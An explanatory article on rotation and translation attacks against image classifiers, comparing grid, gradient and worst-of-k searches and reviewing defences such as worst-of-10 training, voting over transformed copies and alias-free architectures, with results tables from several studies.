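# Rotation and translation attacks on image classifiers, and worst-of-k training against them

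## What is a rotation and translation attack, and how is the worst one found?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "truck" or "seven". In a rotation and translation attack, someone rotates the picture by a modest angle and shifts it a few pixels, choosing the angle and shifts so that the classifier returns a wrong label. A person would still name the object correctly. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2019), the central study of these attacks, compared three ways of searching for the most damaging rotation and shift, and tested ways to make classifiers withstand them.

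### Classifiers, loss and pixel noise

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, define a classifier as a function from such lists to the numbers 1 to k, each representing a class. Here the function is a neural network, a chain of layers with many adjustable parameters. Training sets those parameters using a loss, a number L that is small when the network's output fits the correct label and large when it does not. A common choice is cross-entropy, for which the network assigns a probability to every class and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, the direction of steepest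 increase, and moves the parameters the other way. An attacker can do much the same calculation, but keep the network fixed and change the picture to increase the loss.

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would give it the same label, but which the classifier gets wrong. Anyone can check whether the label is wrong, but it is much harder to define a slight change, because a precise definition would require a formal account of human perception. By convention, most research counts a change as slight if the pixel distance between the changed picture and the original is below some small number ε. Serban and colleagues list three such distances: L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the two pictures' pixel values, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. "Pixel noise" here means a change whose L∞ distance is at most ε.

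Pictures that are close in pixel distance look alike, but so can pictures that are far apart. Suppose a 32 × 32 greyscale picture, with a black left half (value 0) and a white right half (value 1), is shifted one pixel to the right. Only one column of 32 pixels changes, from white to black, and hardly anyone would notice. But the L∞ distance between the two pictures is 1, the largest possible, and an attacker allowed ε = 1 could replace the picture with any other. The L2 distance is √32, or about 5.7, compared with less than 1 for noise of 0.03 on all 1,024 pixels. If the picture had one-pixel stripes instead of a single edge, the same shift would reverse the colour of nearly every pixel. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, use the one-pixel shift to argue that L2 distance is a poor measure of how different two images look. Because such a shift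 is large in pixel distance, a classifier could resist all pixel noise up to a small ε and still fail on a shift that hardly anyone would notice.

### Moving the pixels

Three numbers describe the attack: an angle θ and two shifts, δu across the picture and δv along its height. The rotation comes first, about the centre of the image, and the shift follows. With the centre as the point (0, 0), whatever was at position (u, v) moves to

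u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

A rotation of 30° moves the pixel at (10, 0) to (10 cos 30°, 10 sin 30°), or about (8.66, 5), and a shift of (3, 0) then moves it to about (11.66, 5). Shifting first and then rotating would put it at about (11.26, 6.5) instead. The distance a pixel moves depends on where it starts. A pixel at the centre moves only the 3 pixels of the shift, while the rotation alone moves the corner of a 32 × 32 image by about 11 pixels.

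The position (11.66, 5) falls between pixels, so the attack needs a rule for filling in the new picture's values. Engstrom and colleagues took this rule from *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015), which introduced a network component that learns to straighten or crop its input before the network classifies it. The attack keeps the part of that component that warps images, and the attacker supplies the angle and shifts.

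The calculation runs backwards, from the new picture to the old one, so that every new pixel gets exactly one value. For the new pixel at (12, 5), undoing the shift gives (9, 5), and undoing the rotation gives roughly (10.29, −0.17). That point lies among four pixels of the original. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four, giving each a weight of (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance). The pixel at (10, 0) gets a weight of 0.59, the one at (11, 0) gets 0.24, and the two at (10, −1) and (11, −1) get 0.12 and 0.05. The pixel at (10, 0) gets the largest weight because the rotation and shift move it to (11.66, 5), close to (12, 5). The averaging also blurs fine detail slightly.

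Bilinear interpolation also makes it possible to compute how the loss responds to the angle and to each shift. The new pixel values change continuously as the source point moves. If the program copied the nearest pixel instead, a tiny change of angle would usually alter nothing, and occasionally a value would jump. Jaderberg and colleagues give formulas for the derivatives of the interpolated values, with a special convention for the kinks where the source point crosses from one set of neighbours to another.

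Some source points fall outside the original picture, and the program fills those pixels with black. A rotation produces black wedges at the corners and a shift produces black bars along the edges, while a matching part of the original is cut off. A shift of 3 pixels in both directions on a 32 × 32 picture discards about 18% of it. Any errors could come from this lost content rather than from the rotation or shift itself, so Engstrom and colleagues also ran a control in which a black margin around each picture keeps everything in view.

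### The attack space and the three searches

Write T(x; δu, δv, θ) for the picture x after the transformation and y for its correct label. The attacker wants to solve

max L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y)

over all the values of δu, δv and θ that the rules allow. Those values make up the attack space. The loss is a substitute for what the attacker really cares about, a wrong label, and the match is close without being exact. Among many classes, a network can put a probability of 0.3 on the correct label and still choose it, if no rival gets more, or put 0.45 on it and choose a rival with 0.5. The first case has the higher loss and only the second is an error.

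Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction on three standard datasets of labelled images. The allowed shifts scaled roughly with image size.

| Dataset | Contents | Image size in pixels | Largest shift in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 3 pixels (11%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs in 10 classes | 32 × 32 | 3 pixels (9%) |
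| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | 299 × 299 | 24 pixels (8%) |

These limits are a judgement about what a person would still recognise easily. A 30° tilt is plainly visible, unlike most pixel noise, but a person should still find the right answer obvious.

The first-order attack uses projected gradient descent, a method familiar from pixel-noise attacks. The attacker starts from a random angle and a random pair of shifts, then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to those three numbers by working back through the network, the interpolation and the transformation formula. Despite the word "descent", the attacker then takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the attack space, say by taking the angle to 31°, the attacker moves the value back to the nearest allowed one. This repeats for 200 steps. The attacker needs full knowledge of the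 network, called white-box access, because the gradient depends on every layer. The attack may miss the highest loss, because the loss may have many separate peaks and the steps can end at a nearby, lower one.

Grid search avoids that problem by trying combinations exhaustively. The attacker takes 5 evenly spaced values for each shift and 31 for the angle, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations, and tries them all until the classifier makes a mistake. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, neighbouring grid points are 1.5 pixels or 2° apart. On ImageNet, the angles have the same spacing but the shifts are 12 pixels apart. Exhaustive search is feasible only because the attack has three parameters. It would be infeasible for pixel noise, where even two options per pixel would give 2^784 versions of a single MNIST digit. Engstrom and colleagues treat the grid search result as the ground truth for judging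 other searches, though strictly it is a bound, because a classifier that classifies the image correctly at all 775 points may still fail between them.

In a worst-of-k attack, the attacker draws k transformations at random from the attack space, runs the classifier on each, and keeps the one on which it does worst. With k = 1 this is a single random transformation, and as k grows it comes closer to a full search. The usual choice is k = 10. If a share p of the attack space fools the classifier on a given picture, the chance that at least one of k independent draws fools it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For k = 10, this is 89% when p is 20%, 40% when p is 5%, and just under 10% when p is 1%. The attack is therefore much more likely to succeed on pictures with large regions of failure than on those with a few isolated ones.

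Neither grid search nor worst-of-k uses gradients, so both work with black-box access, where the attacker can submit pictures to the classifier and see its outputs but knows nothing about the network inside. In worst-of-k, the attacker can submit all k pictures at once, because none of them depends on the outputs for the others. Worst-of-10 takes 10 runs of the network per picture, compared with 775 for a complete grid search and 200 for the first-order attack, which also needs a backward pass in each run to compute the gradient.

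### Earlier work and the paper's history

Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard's *Manitest* (2015) with first observing that small rotations and translations fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fawzi and Frossard looked for the smallest transformation that changes the classifier's label, rather than the worst one within a fixed range, and used its size to measure how stable the classifier is. This required a way to compare different transformations, such as a 10° rotation and a 2-pixel shift. They used geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest path of gradual transformations from the original image to the transformed one, calculated by adding up the small pixel distances between successive stages. Direct pixel distance between the two images would stop growing once an object had moved clear of its original position, however much further it moved or turned.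 Their program searches a grid of transformations in order of distance from the original image and stops when the label changes. The computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which limits the method to simple families of transformations.

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017; published at CVPR 2018), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the outward search with gradient steps. Their algorithm, ManiFool, computes the direction that pushes the picture towards another class, keeps only the part that an allowed transformation can produce, takes a step, and repeats until the label changes. It does this separately for each of the most likely rival classes and returns the smallest transformation it finds. ManiFool was faster, which let them study networks trained on ImageNet, in what they describe as the first quantitative study of this kind at that scale.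 Engstrom and colleagues, who describe the paper as concurrent with their own work, object that geodesic distance is harder to interpret than a range of angles and shifts, and that nobody knows how close ManiFool comes to the result of an exhaustive search.

Xiao and colleagues let the attacker choose a separate displacement for each pixel of the new picture, so an MNIST digit has 1,568 adjustable numbers instead of three. An optimiser looks for displacements that produce a chosen wrong label, with a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels' displacements. Sliding the whole picture therefore incurs no penalty. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, in a 2017 personal communication that Engstrom and colleagues cite, combined a slight rotation and a few flipped pixels with pixel noise. Both attacks need gradients from the target network or a substitute for it.

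The MIT study began as a short workshop paper in December 2017, *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, by Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues. It used only MNIST, and its main target was a network that three of the four authors had earlier trained, with two other colleagues, to resist pixel noise. They tried the first-order attack and a finer grid than the later one, with shifts one pixel apart and 100 angles, or 4,900 combinations. They did not cite Manitest. The June 2019 version, published at the machine learning conference ICML, has a fifth author, Brandon Tran, and a new title. It adds CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the worst-of-k attack and the defences.

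By then it was already known that rotations and shifts can fool a classifier, and the 2019 paper does not present this as new. The findings it presents as new concern the search: an attacker needs only a rotation and a shift, a few random tries usually find a combination that works, and gradient-based search is unreliable here although it works well for pixel noise. The paper also claims to go beyond random augmentation in defending against the attack, chiefly by training on the worst of ten random transformations.

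## How often do classifiers fail, and why does gradient search miss the failures?

Engstrom and colleagues ran their searches on classifiers that were close to the best of their time. All were convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole picture. The MNIST network was small, and the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were versions of the widely used ResNet design. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. "Random" means after one random rotation and shift. In the grid columns, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every rotation and shift on the grid.

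| Dataset | Natural | Random | Grid | Grid, shifts only | Grid, rotations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 | 89.8 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 66.2 | 24.7 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 | 45.0 |

For almost every picture, some combination of rotation and shift makes the CIFAR-10 network fail. Even a single random transformation lowers its accuracy by about 32 points. The ImageNet network starts with lower accuracy because it has 1,000 classes to choose from, and grid search still makes it misclassify more than half of the images it originally got right.

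Rotations do more damage than shifts on all three datasets, although the two grids are of similar size (31 angles against 25 pairs of shifts). This partly reflects the limits chosen for the attack space, because there is no common scale for comparing a 30° rotation with a shift of 10% of the picture's width. On MNIST the combination matters most. Shifts alone defeat the network on about 9.5% of the digits and rotations alone on about 28%, for a total of at most 38%, yet the full grid defeats it on 73%. At least a third of the digits therefore fail only when the attacker rotates and shifts at once.

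Standard training for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks already includes some shifts, because its random crops cut each picture slightly differently every time. When Engstrom and colleagues trained without crops, grid accuracy on ImageNet fell from 31.4% to 16.5%, and accuracy under shifts alone fell from 60.4% to 45.2%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under shifts alone fell from 66.2% to 46.1%. Rotation accuracy also fell by 6 to 11 points on both datasets, even though cropping does not rotate the image.

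### Does lost image content explain the errors?

Engstrom and colleagues ran their control for lost content on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They placed each picture on a "black canvas" that left a margin around it, and trained new networks on these padded pictures so that the margin would be familiar. The control also addresses the concern that the networks were reacting to unfamiliar black wedges in the corners, because the filled-in pixels blend into the black margin.

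Grid accuracy was 6.6% on CIFAR-10, only 4 points higher than before, and 15.4% on ImageNet, 16 points lower, so lost content cannot be the main cause. Results for shifts alone were mixed. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 66.2% to 83.4%, so lost content may well explain some of the original shift errors there. ImageNet accuracy fell from 60.4% to 28.0%, for reasons that remain unclear. Accuracy under rotations alone roughly halved on both datasets.

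Engstrom and colleagues briefly tried mirror padding, which fills the empty pixels with a reflection of the picture instead of black. Networks trained with one kind of padding lost considerable accuracy when tested with the other.

### Ten random tries against 200 gradient steps

The next table shows the accuracy of the same standard networks after each search. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

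| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| First-order attack, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search fooled the classifier about as often as one random rotation and translation. Gradient search did noticeably better than a single random try only on MNIST, and trying ten random transformations worked better still. Each step was 1% of the allowed range, so the search probably didn't fail for lack of steps.

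To find out why gradient search misses failures, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few randomly chosen images against rotation angle and horizontal shift. The loss surface had many separate peaks, most of them low, so the search often ended on a low peak where the network still gave the right label. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient is close to zero and gives the search almost no direction.

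For pixel noise, by contrast, earlier researchers had found that gradient searches from different starting points reach peaks of similar loss, so an attacker can use almost any of them. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that rotations and translations behave differently because they have so few parameters. An attacker who can change thousands of pixels will usually find one that still raises the loss, but an attacker who can change only one angle and two shifts soon runs out of ways to raise it.

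They also marked every angle at which the network failed on 50 random ImageNet pictures. The failing angles were scattered rather than forming a single block beginning at some critical tilt, so a network might be right at 10°, wrong at 12° and right again at 14°. Testing only the extreme angles would miss many failures.

In this comparison, the gradient attack started from only one point per image. Restarting it from ten random points and keeping the worst result from any step would be at least as strong as worst-of-10 from the same points. But that would take 2,000 forward and backward passes, while the complete grid needs only 775 forward passes.

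### Why ten tries can be enough

If a share p of the attack space fools the network on a given picture, k random tries find a failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, the grid contains roughly 8 failing points, which grid search always finds and ten random tries usually miss.

Pictures differ widely in p, the chance that a random transformation causes an error. On CIFAR-10 the average is 39%. If every picture had p = 0.39, worst-of-10 would leave an accuracy of 0.61^10, or about 0.7%. The measured accuracy was 20.1%, so the failures must be concentrated on some pictures and rare on others. Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted failing grid points for each picture. Most pictures had only a few, but a substantial minority failed at 20% or more of the grid. On MNIST that minority was about 10% of the digits that the network had originally classified correctly.

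The claim that a few random tries usually suffice therefore holds better for some datasets than for others. Worst-of-10 produced 81% of grid search's drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, 63% on ImageNet and only 35% on MNIST. Ten tries are an efficient attack on all three datasets, but surviving them is weak evidence that a classifier is safe, especially if the remaining failures occupy small parts of the attack space.

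### Do larger and newer classifiers still fail?

These networks are small by later standards, and more data and better designs might remove the problem. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested this for shifts that are gentler and more natural than those in the 2019 attack. The shifts imitate a slight turn of the camera, which removes a strip of the scene from one side of the picture and adds a new strip on the other. Shifman and Weiss resized each ImageNet picture to 256 × 256 pixels, cut out a 224 × 224 window and moved the window by a few pixels, so no black bars appear. They used 1,000 pictures in which the labelled object stays inside every possible window.

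The models tested included ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels; open-CLIP, trained on two billion captioned pictures; and DINOv2, trained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which at least one shift, up to the stated size, changed the output. The output is the label in the first four columns of numbers and the nearest neighbour in the last. The nearest neighbour is the picture that the network's internal representation ranks as most similar among 1,300 others of the same class.

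| Model | Label, 1 px | Label, 3 px | Label, 5 px | Label, 9 px | Nearest neighbour, 1 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.6 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 5.7 | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 34.4 |
| open-CLIP | 14.6 | 25.5 | 30.6 | 34.8 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 6.6 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 15.8 | 37.6 |

Shifman and Weiss's headline figure, that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of pictures in leading models, comes from the last column, which measures changes in the nearest neighbour rather than the label. Choosing one photograph of a golf ball from 1,300 others is a much finer decision than choosing the label "golf ball", and a tiny change can reorder close candidates. The nearest-neighbour result matters to people who use these networks to search for similar pictures or as a component of another system. For classification, the label figures are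 more relevant. The worst one-pixel shift changed 6.6% of DINOv2's labels, which is still a surprising weakness, and a single random one-pixel shift changed 2.4%.

The label figures can't be compared directly with grid accuracy, because they also count changes from a wrong label to a right one. They suggest that newer networks resist shifts better than ResNet-50, and that the amount of training data is not the reason. ConvNeXt-L was slightly steadier than DINOv2 despite training on far fewer images, and open-CLIP was less steady than ResNet-50.

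Shifman and Weiss also proposed a remedy that needs no retraining. Before classifying a 224 × 224 picture, their program scores every 140 × 140 crop inside it and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. Even a fixed random filter can produce the scores, because the program only has to pick the same crop after the picture moves, even if that crop isn't a good one. A one-pixel shift changes the positions of most crops but not their pixels or scores, so the same crop usually scores highest.

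They could prove a bound for this. For an n × n picture, k × k crops (k here is the width of a crop, not a number of tries) and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the chance that no shift changes the output is at least

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

provided that the highest score is equally likely to fall on any crop. With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is (83/87)², or 91%. For shifts of up to 9 pixels it falls to 42%. Actual performance was better, because networks often give two different crops the same label. With one version of the scoring, the share of DINOv2's labels that a one-pixel shift could change fell from 6.6% to 1.2%, and at 9 pixels from 15.8% to 10.6%.

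The method lowered DINOv2's accuracy by 1.7 points, from 84.1% to 82.4%, and ConvNeXt-L's by 4.5 points. Shifman and Weiss call the trade-off "modest", which fits some networks better than others. The guarantee covers only shifts by whole pixels. A small rotation recalculates nearly every pixel value, so the program cannot find the same crop again.

### Aliasing

Moving a picture by one pixel can change a network's output even though the network applies the same filters everywhere. The usual explanation is aliasing, the distortion caused by sampling a signal too coarsely to capture its detail. Many networks shrink their internal pictures by keeping every second value. This turns a row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 0, but if the row is shifted by one pixel, the result is 1, 1, 1. If the network first averages neighbouring values, it gets 0.5 throughout in both cases,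 because averaging removes detail that is too fine for the coarser grid to represent.

Vision transformers such as DINOv2 have a related problem. They cut the picture into separate square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a list of numbers before comparing the patches. If the picture moves by 3 pixels, the contents of every patch change slightly. Shifman and Weiss observed that DINOv2's confidence in the right label rises and falls in waves as the picture slides sideways, and they attribute this to the patches. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, found further support for this explanation in tasks other than classification. Running DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 with the patch grid in four positions and averaging the results improved their performance at outlining objects and matching points between pictures, without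 retraining.

The best evidence that aliasing causes the failures comes from removing it. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) rebuilt a vision transformer called XCiT so that shifting the input causes a corresponding shift at each internal stage and leaves the final output almost unchanged. They filtered out fine detail before every shrinking step and removed the signals that encode each patch's position. They kept XCiT's form of attention, the operation that combines information across patches, because it already behaves consistently under shifts.

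They then tried all 169 cyclic shifts of up to 6 whole pixels in each direction, where the strip that leaves one side of the picture reappears on the other. Under the worst shift, the ordinary XCiT-Small's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, while the alias-free version's fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%. The gap was wider for a smaller pair of networks, where the ordinary one fell from 70.4% to 50.9% and the alias-free one from 70.5% to 69.9%.

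Cyclic shifts suit this design because no content enters or leaves the image. A network that withstands them may still fail when a real camera moves. Shifman and Weiss had tested an earlier alias-free convolutional network, built to withstand cyclic shifts, and realistic one-pixel shifts still changed 2.7% of its labels. That is less than half of DINOv2's rate, though the convolutional network was also 9 points less accurate. Michaeli and Soudry found that their transformer withstood realistic shifts better than the ordinary XCiT and three other transformer designs, but was not immune to them. Training it took 487 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 for the ordinary XCiT. They did not test rotations, and a method that works against shifts may not work against rotations.

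### Vision-language models

Many people now classify pictures by asking a vision-language model, which gives a written answer to a question about a picture. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested such models with cyclic sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels and with rotations of 30° in either direction, enlarging the frame so that nothing was cut off. On 560 picture-and-question pairs, at least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer in 19% of cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash's in 17%. For rotations, the figures were 15% and 16%. Newer models have since replaced both models.

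Some changes in answers when an image is rotated may be legitimate, because the answer to a question like "Is the squirrel climbing up?" can depend on the image's orientation. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated questions that depend on orientation from questions that don't, and tested one open model on both kinds over a full circle of rotations. Answers changed more often for the orientation-dependent questions, but a considerable number changed for the others too.

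*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, with eight shifts and two rotations of each picture and about 3,500 pictures in each run. A shift changed the answer in 6.2% of trials and a rotation in 12.2%, but shifts changed the answer at least once for 16.8% of pictures and rotations for 16.6%, because each picture was shifted four times as often as it was rotated. As on CIFAR-10, the failures cluster on certain pictures. If every picture had the same 6.2% risk on each independent trial, eight shifts would have changed the answer for 40% of pictures rather than 16.8%.

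Changed answers include corrections as well as new errors. Wani and colleagues found that shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones, so average accuracy barely changed. Only the new errors help an attacker. When the model was originally right, shifts caused errors in about 4% of trials and rotations in about 9%. Larger models in the same family were more accurate, but their answers were no more stable overall, although that comparison also includes other changes, such as misleading text written across the picture.

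Much smaller rotations can change a model's answers when the questions are hard. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, rotated medical images by between 1.5° and 4°, repeatedly drawing new angles for each question. At least one rotation changed the answer for 57% of 192 questions with Qwen3-VL-8B and for 63% of 200 questions with Gemma-3-12B. These rates are much higher than Wani and colleagues', but Jung and colleagues made more attempts per question, left out questions that a model could answer without the picture, and had the models write out their reasoning, so that one altered word early on could lead to a different conclusion. They also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which changed their answers on 9.6% and 21.7% of science questions, but that experiment varied the picture's brightness, not its angle or position.

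## How does worst-of-k training work, and how much does it help?

A developer can defend against these attacks by running the attacker's search during training. Ordinary training looks for network parameters w that give a small average loss on the training pictures. Robust training replaces each picture's loss with the worst loss that any allowed rotation and shift can produce:

min over w of [ average over (x, y) of [ max over (δu, δv, θ) of L(w; T(x; δu, δv, θ), y) ] ]

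The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from before, and the outer minimum is the developer's. Training has to solve the inner problem afresh for every picture at every step, because each change to w can change which transformation is worst. Grid search would therefore multiply the training time by hundreds. Gradient search is cheaper, but Engstrom and colleagues ruled it out because it so often stops on a low peak of the loss surface. They settled for a rough approximation, the worst of ten random draws:

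1. Take a batch of training pictures with their labels.
2. For each picture, draw 10 transformations uniformly at random from the attack space.
3. Run the current network on all 10 transformed copies and compute the loss on each.
4. Keep the copy with the highest loss and discard the other nine.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to w, and update w to reduce it.
6. Move on to the next batch, with new draws each time a picture comes round again.

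An ordinary training step needs one forward pass and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Worst-of-10 needs ten forward passes but only one backward pass, because the nine discarded copies are not used in the update. If forward and backward passes take equally long, a worst-of-10 step takes 5.5 times as long as an ordinary one (11 passes instead of 2). Engstrom and colleagues put the increase in training time at roughly six times.

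The extra passes help find the network's mistakes. If 5% of the attack space fools the network on some picture, random augmentation trains on a failing copy 5% of the time, while ten draws include at least one failing copy 40% of the time. As the failing regions shrink, random augmentation trains more often on copies that the network already classifies correctly.

### Accuracy after training

The table compares three kinds of training, using the same networks and attack space as before. All figures are percentages of test images.

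| Dataset | Training | Natural | One random transformation | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
| MNIST | Random augmentation | 99.5 | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
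| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

Random augmentation accounts for nearly all of the gain on MNIST and most of it on CIFAR-10, where worst-of-10 adds another 10 points. On ImageNet, random augmentation adds only 1.5 points of grid accuracy to standard training, while worst-of-10 adds 21. Almost all of the worst-of-10 gain on ImageNet comes from better handling of rotations. Accuracy under rotations alone rose from 45.0% to 61.1%, and under shifts alone only from 60.4% to 61.2%.

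Training with rotations up to 40° and shifts up to 13% of the image size, a wider range than the attacker may use, had a small effect. It raised the grid accuracy of worst-of-10 networks to 71.2% on CIFAR-10 and 97.9% on MNIST, but lowered it to 50.2% on ImageNet.

Random augmentation also lowered the ImageNet network's natural accuracy by 10 points, while worst-of-10 did not lower it. Engstrom and colleagues do not explain the difference. The drop occurred in more than one run, as natural accuracy also fell by 9 points when they used random augmentation on pictures padded with a black margin. The randomly augmented network scored 45.7% under shifts alone, well below the standard network and almost the same as a network trained without random crops (45.2%). This suggests that random augmentation may have replaced the usual crops in that run, in which case the comparison with worst-of-10 would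 mix two changes. The advantage of worst-of-10 over random augmentation is therefore less certain on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

A worst-of-10 attack is too weak to test these defences. The randomly augmented CIFAR-10 network had 79.9% accuracy against it but only 58.9% against grid search.

### Voting over random copies

Engstrom and colleagues also tried a defence that needs no change to the network. The program makes several copies of each image, randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5% of the image size. It classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Classifying n copies takes n times as long as classifying one.

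Voting amplifies the network's usual behavior on pictures close to the one it receives. With nine copies, the right label wins an outright majority 98% of the time if the network labels a random copy correctly with probability 0.8, but only 27% of the time if that probability is 0.4.

| Network | Natural, single | Natural, vote | Grid, single | Grid, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 98.7 | 26.0 | 18.8 |
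| MNIST, worst-of-10 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 80.4 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 69.2 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10, wider range | 91.0 | 93.4 | 71.2 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 73.2 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 52.8 | 56.5 |

Voting over randomly transformed copies of an image works best on CIFAR-10 networks that already classify most transformed images correctly, where it raises both grid accuracy and natural accuracy. It lowered both for the standard MNIST network. The standard CIFAR-10 network gained 5 points of grid accuracy but lost 12 points of natural accuracy, because it often misclassifies the random copies.

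The wider training range matters more when the program uses voting. An attacker may rotate the picture by 30°, and the program may rotate a copy of it by another 15° before voting, so the network can receive a copy rotated by 45°. Networks trained on rotations of up to 40° should handle more of these copies, and they gained more from voting on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On ImageNet, the two training ranges gave almost the same result.

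Shifted copies can also help against pixel noise. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shifted each picture by every whole-pixel offset in a small range. They computed the network's internal features for each copy, realigned the features and averaged them. For a CIFAR-10 network already trained against pixel noise, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of pixel-noise attacks, from 44.1% to 49.8% and hardly changed natural accuracy. Under a different attack, with 100 gradient steps, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 55.2%, but only to 52.4% if the attacker knew about the defence and computed gradients through every copy.

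### The border fill

All the networks in the first table were trained and tested on images whose empty corners and edges were filled with black. When Engstrom and colleagues changed the fill for CIFAR-10, much of the robustness disappeared. The networks in that experiment were trained with random augmentation, not worst-of-10 training.

| Fill during training | Grid accuracy, black fill | Grid accuracy, mirrored fill |
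|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.9 | 40.6 |
| Mirrored | 41.5 | 54.0 |
| One or the other at random | 57.0 | 52.6 |

The network trained with black borders lost 19 points of accuracy when the attacker used mirrored ones. On a single random transformation, the same change lowered its accuracy by only about 3 points (91.1% to 87.7%), so a test of average accuracy would have mostly missed the problem. Training on both fills recovered most of the lost accuracy. But when a real camera tilts, new scenery enters the corners, and neither fill imitates that well. Grid accuracy with black borders may therefore overstate how accurate a network would be on images from a tilted camera.

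### Penalising changes in the prediction

Worst-of-10 training asks the network to get the worst copy right. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a second demand, that the network should give the transformed copy x′ nearly the same output as the original x. For each picture, training minimises

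L(f(x′), y) + λ D(f(x′), f(x))

where f(x) stands for the network's output, D measures the difference between two outputs, and the weight λ sets how much that difference counts. Their main choice for D was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities by summing p′ log(p′/p) over the classes. If the network gives the right class 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on the copy, with one other class taking the rest, the divergence is about 0.31. The label is right both times, yet the penalty still pushes the two outputs together. In this version, the search keeps whichever of the ten copies changes the output most, rather than the one with the highest loss.

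The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over five training runs. The gradient-search and rotation-equivariant rows come up further on.

| Network and training | Natural | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1 | 9.5 |
| Random augmentation | 89.9 | 58.3 |
| Random augmentation with penalty | 89.3 | 73.5 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.8 | 71.2 |
| Worst-of-10 with penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 |
| Gradient search | 91.8 | 69.7 |
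| Gradient search with penalty | 90.0 | 78.9 |
| Rotation-equivariant network, standard | 93.4 | 16.9 |
| Rotation-equivariant network, random augmentation | 93.1 | 71.6 |

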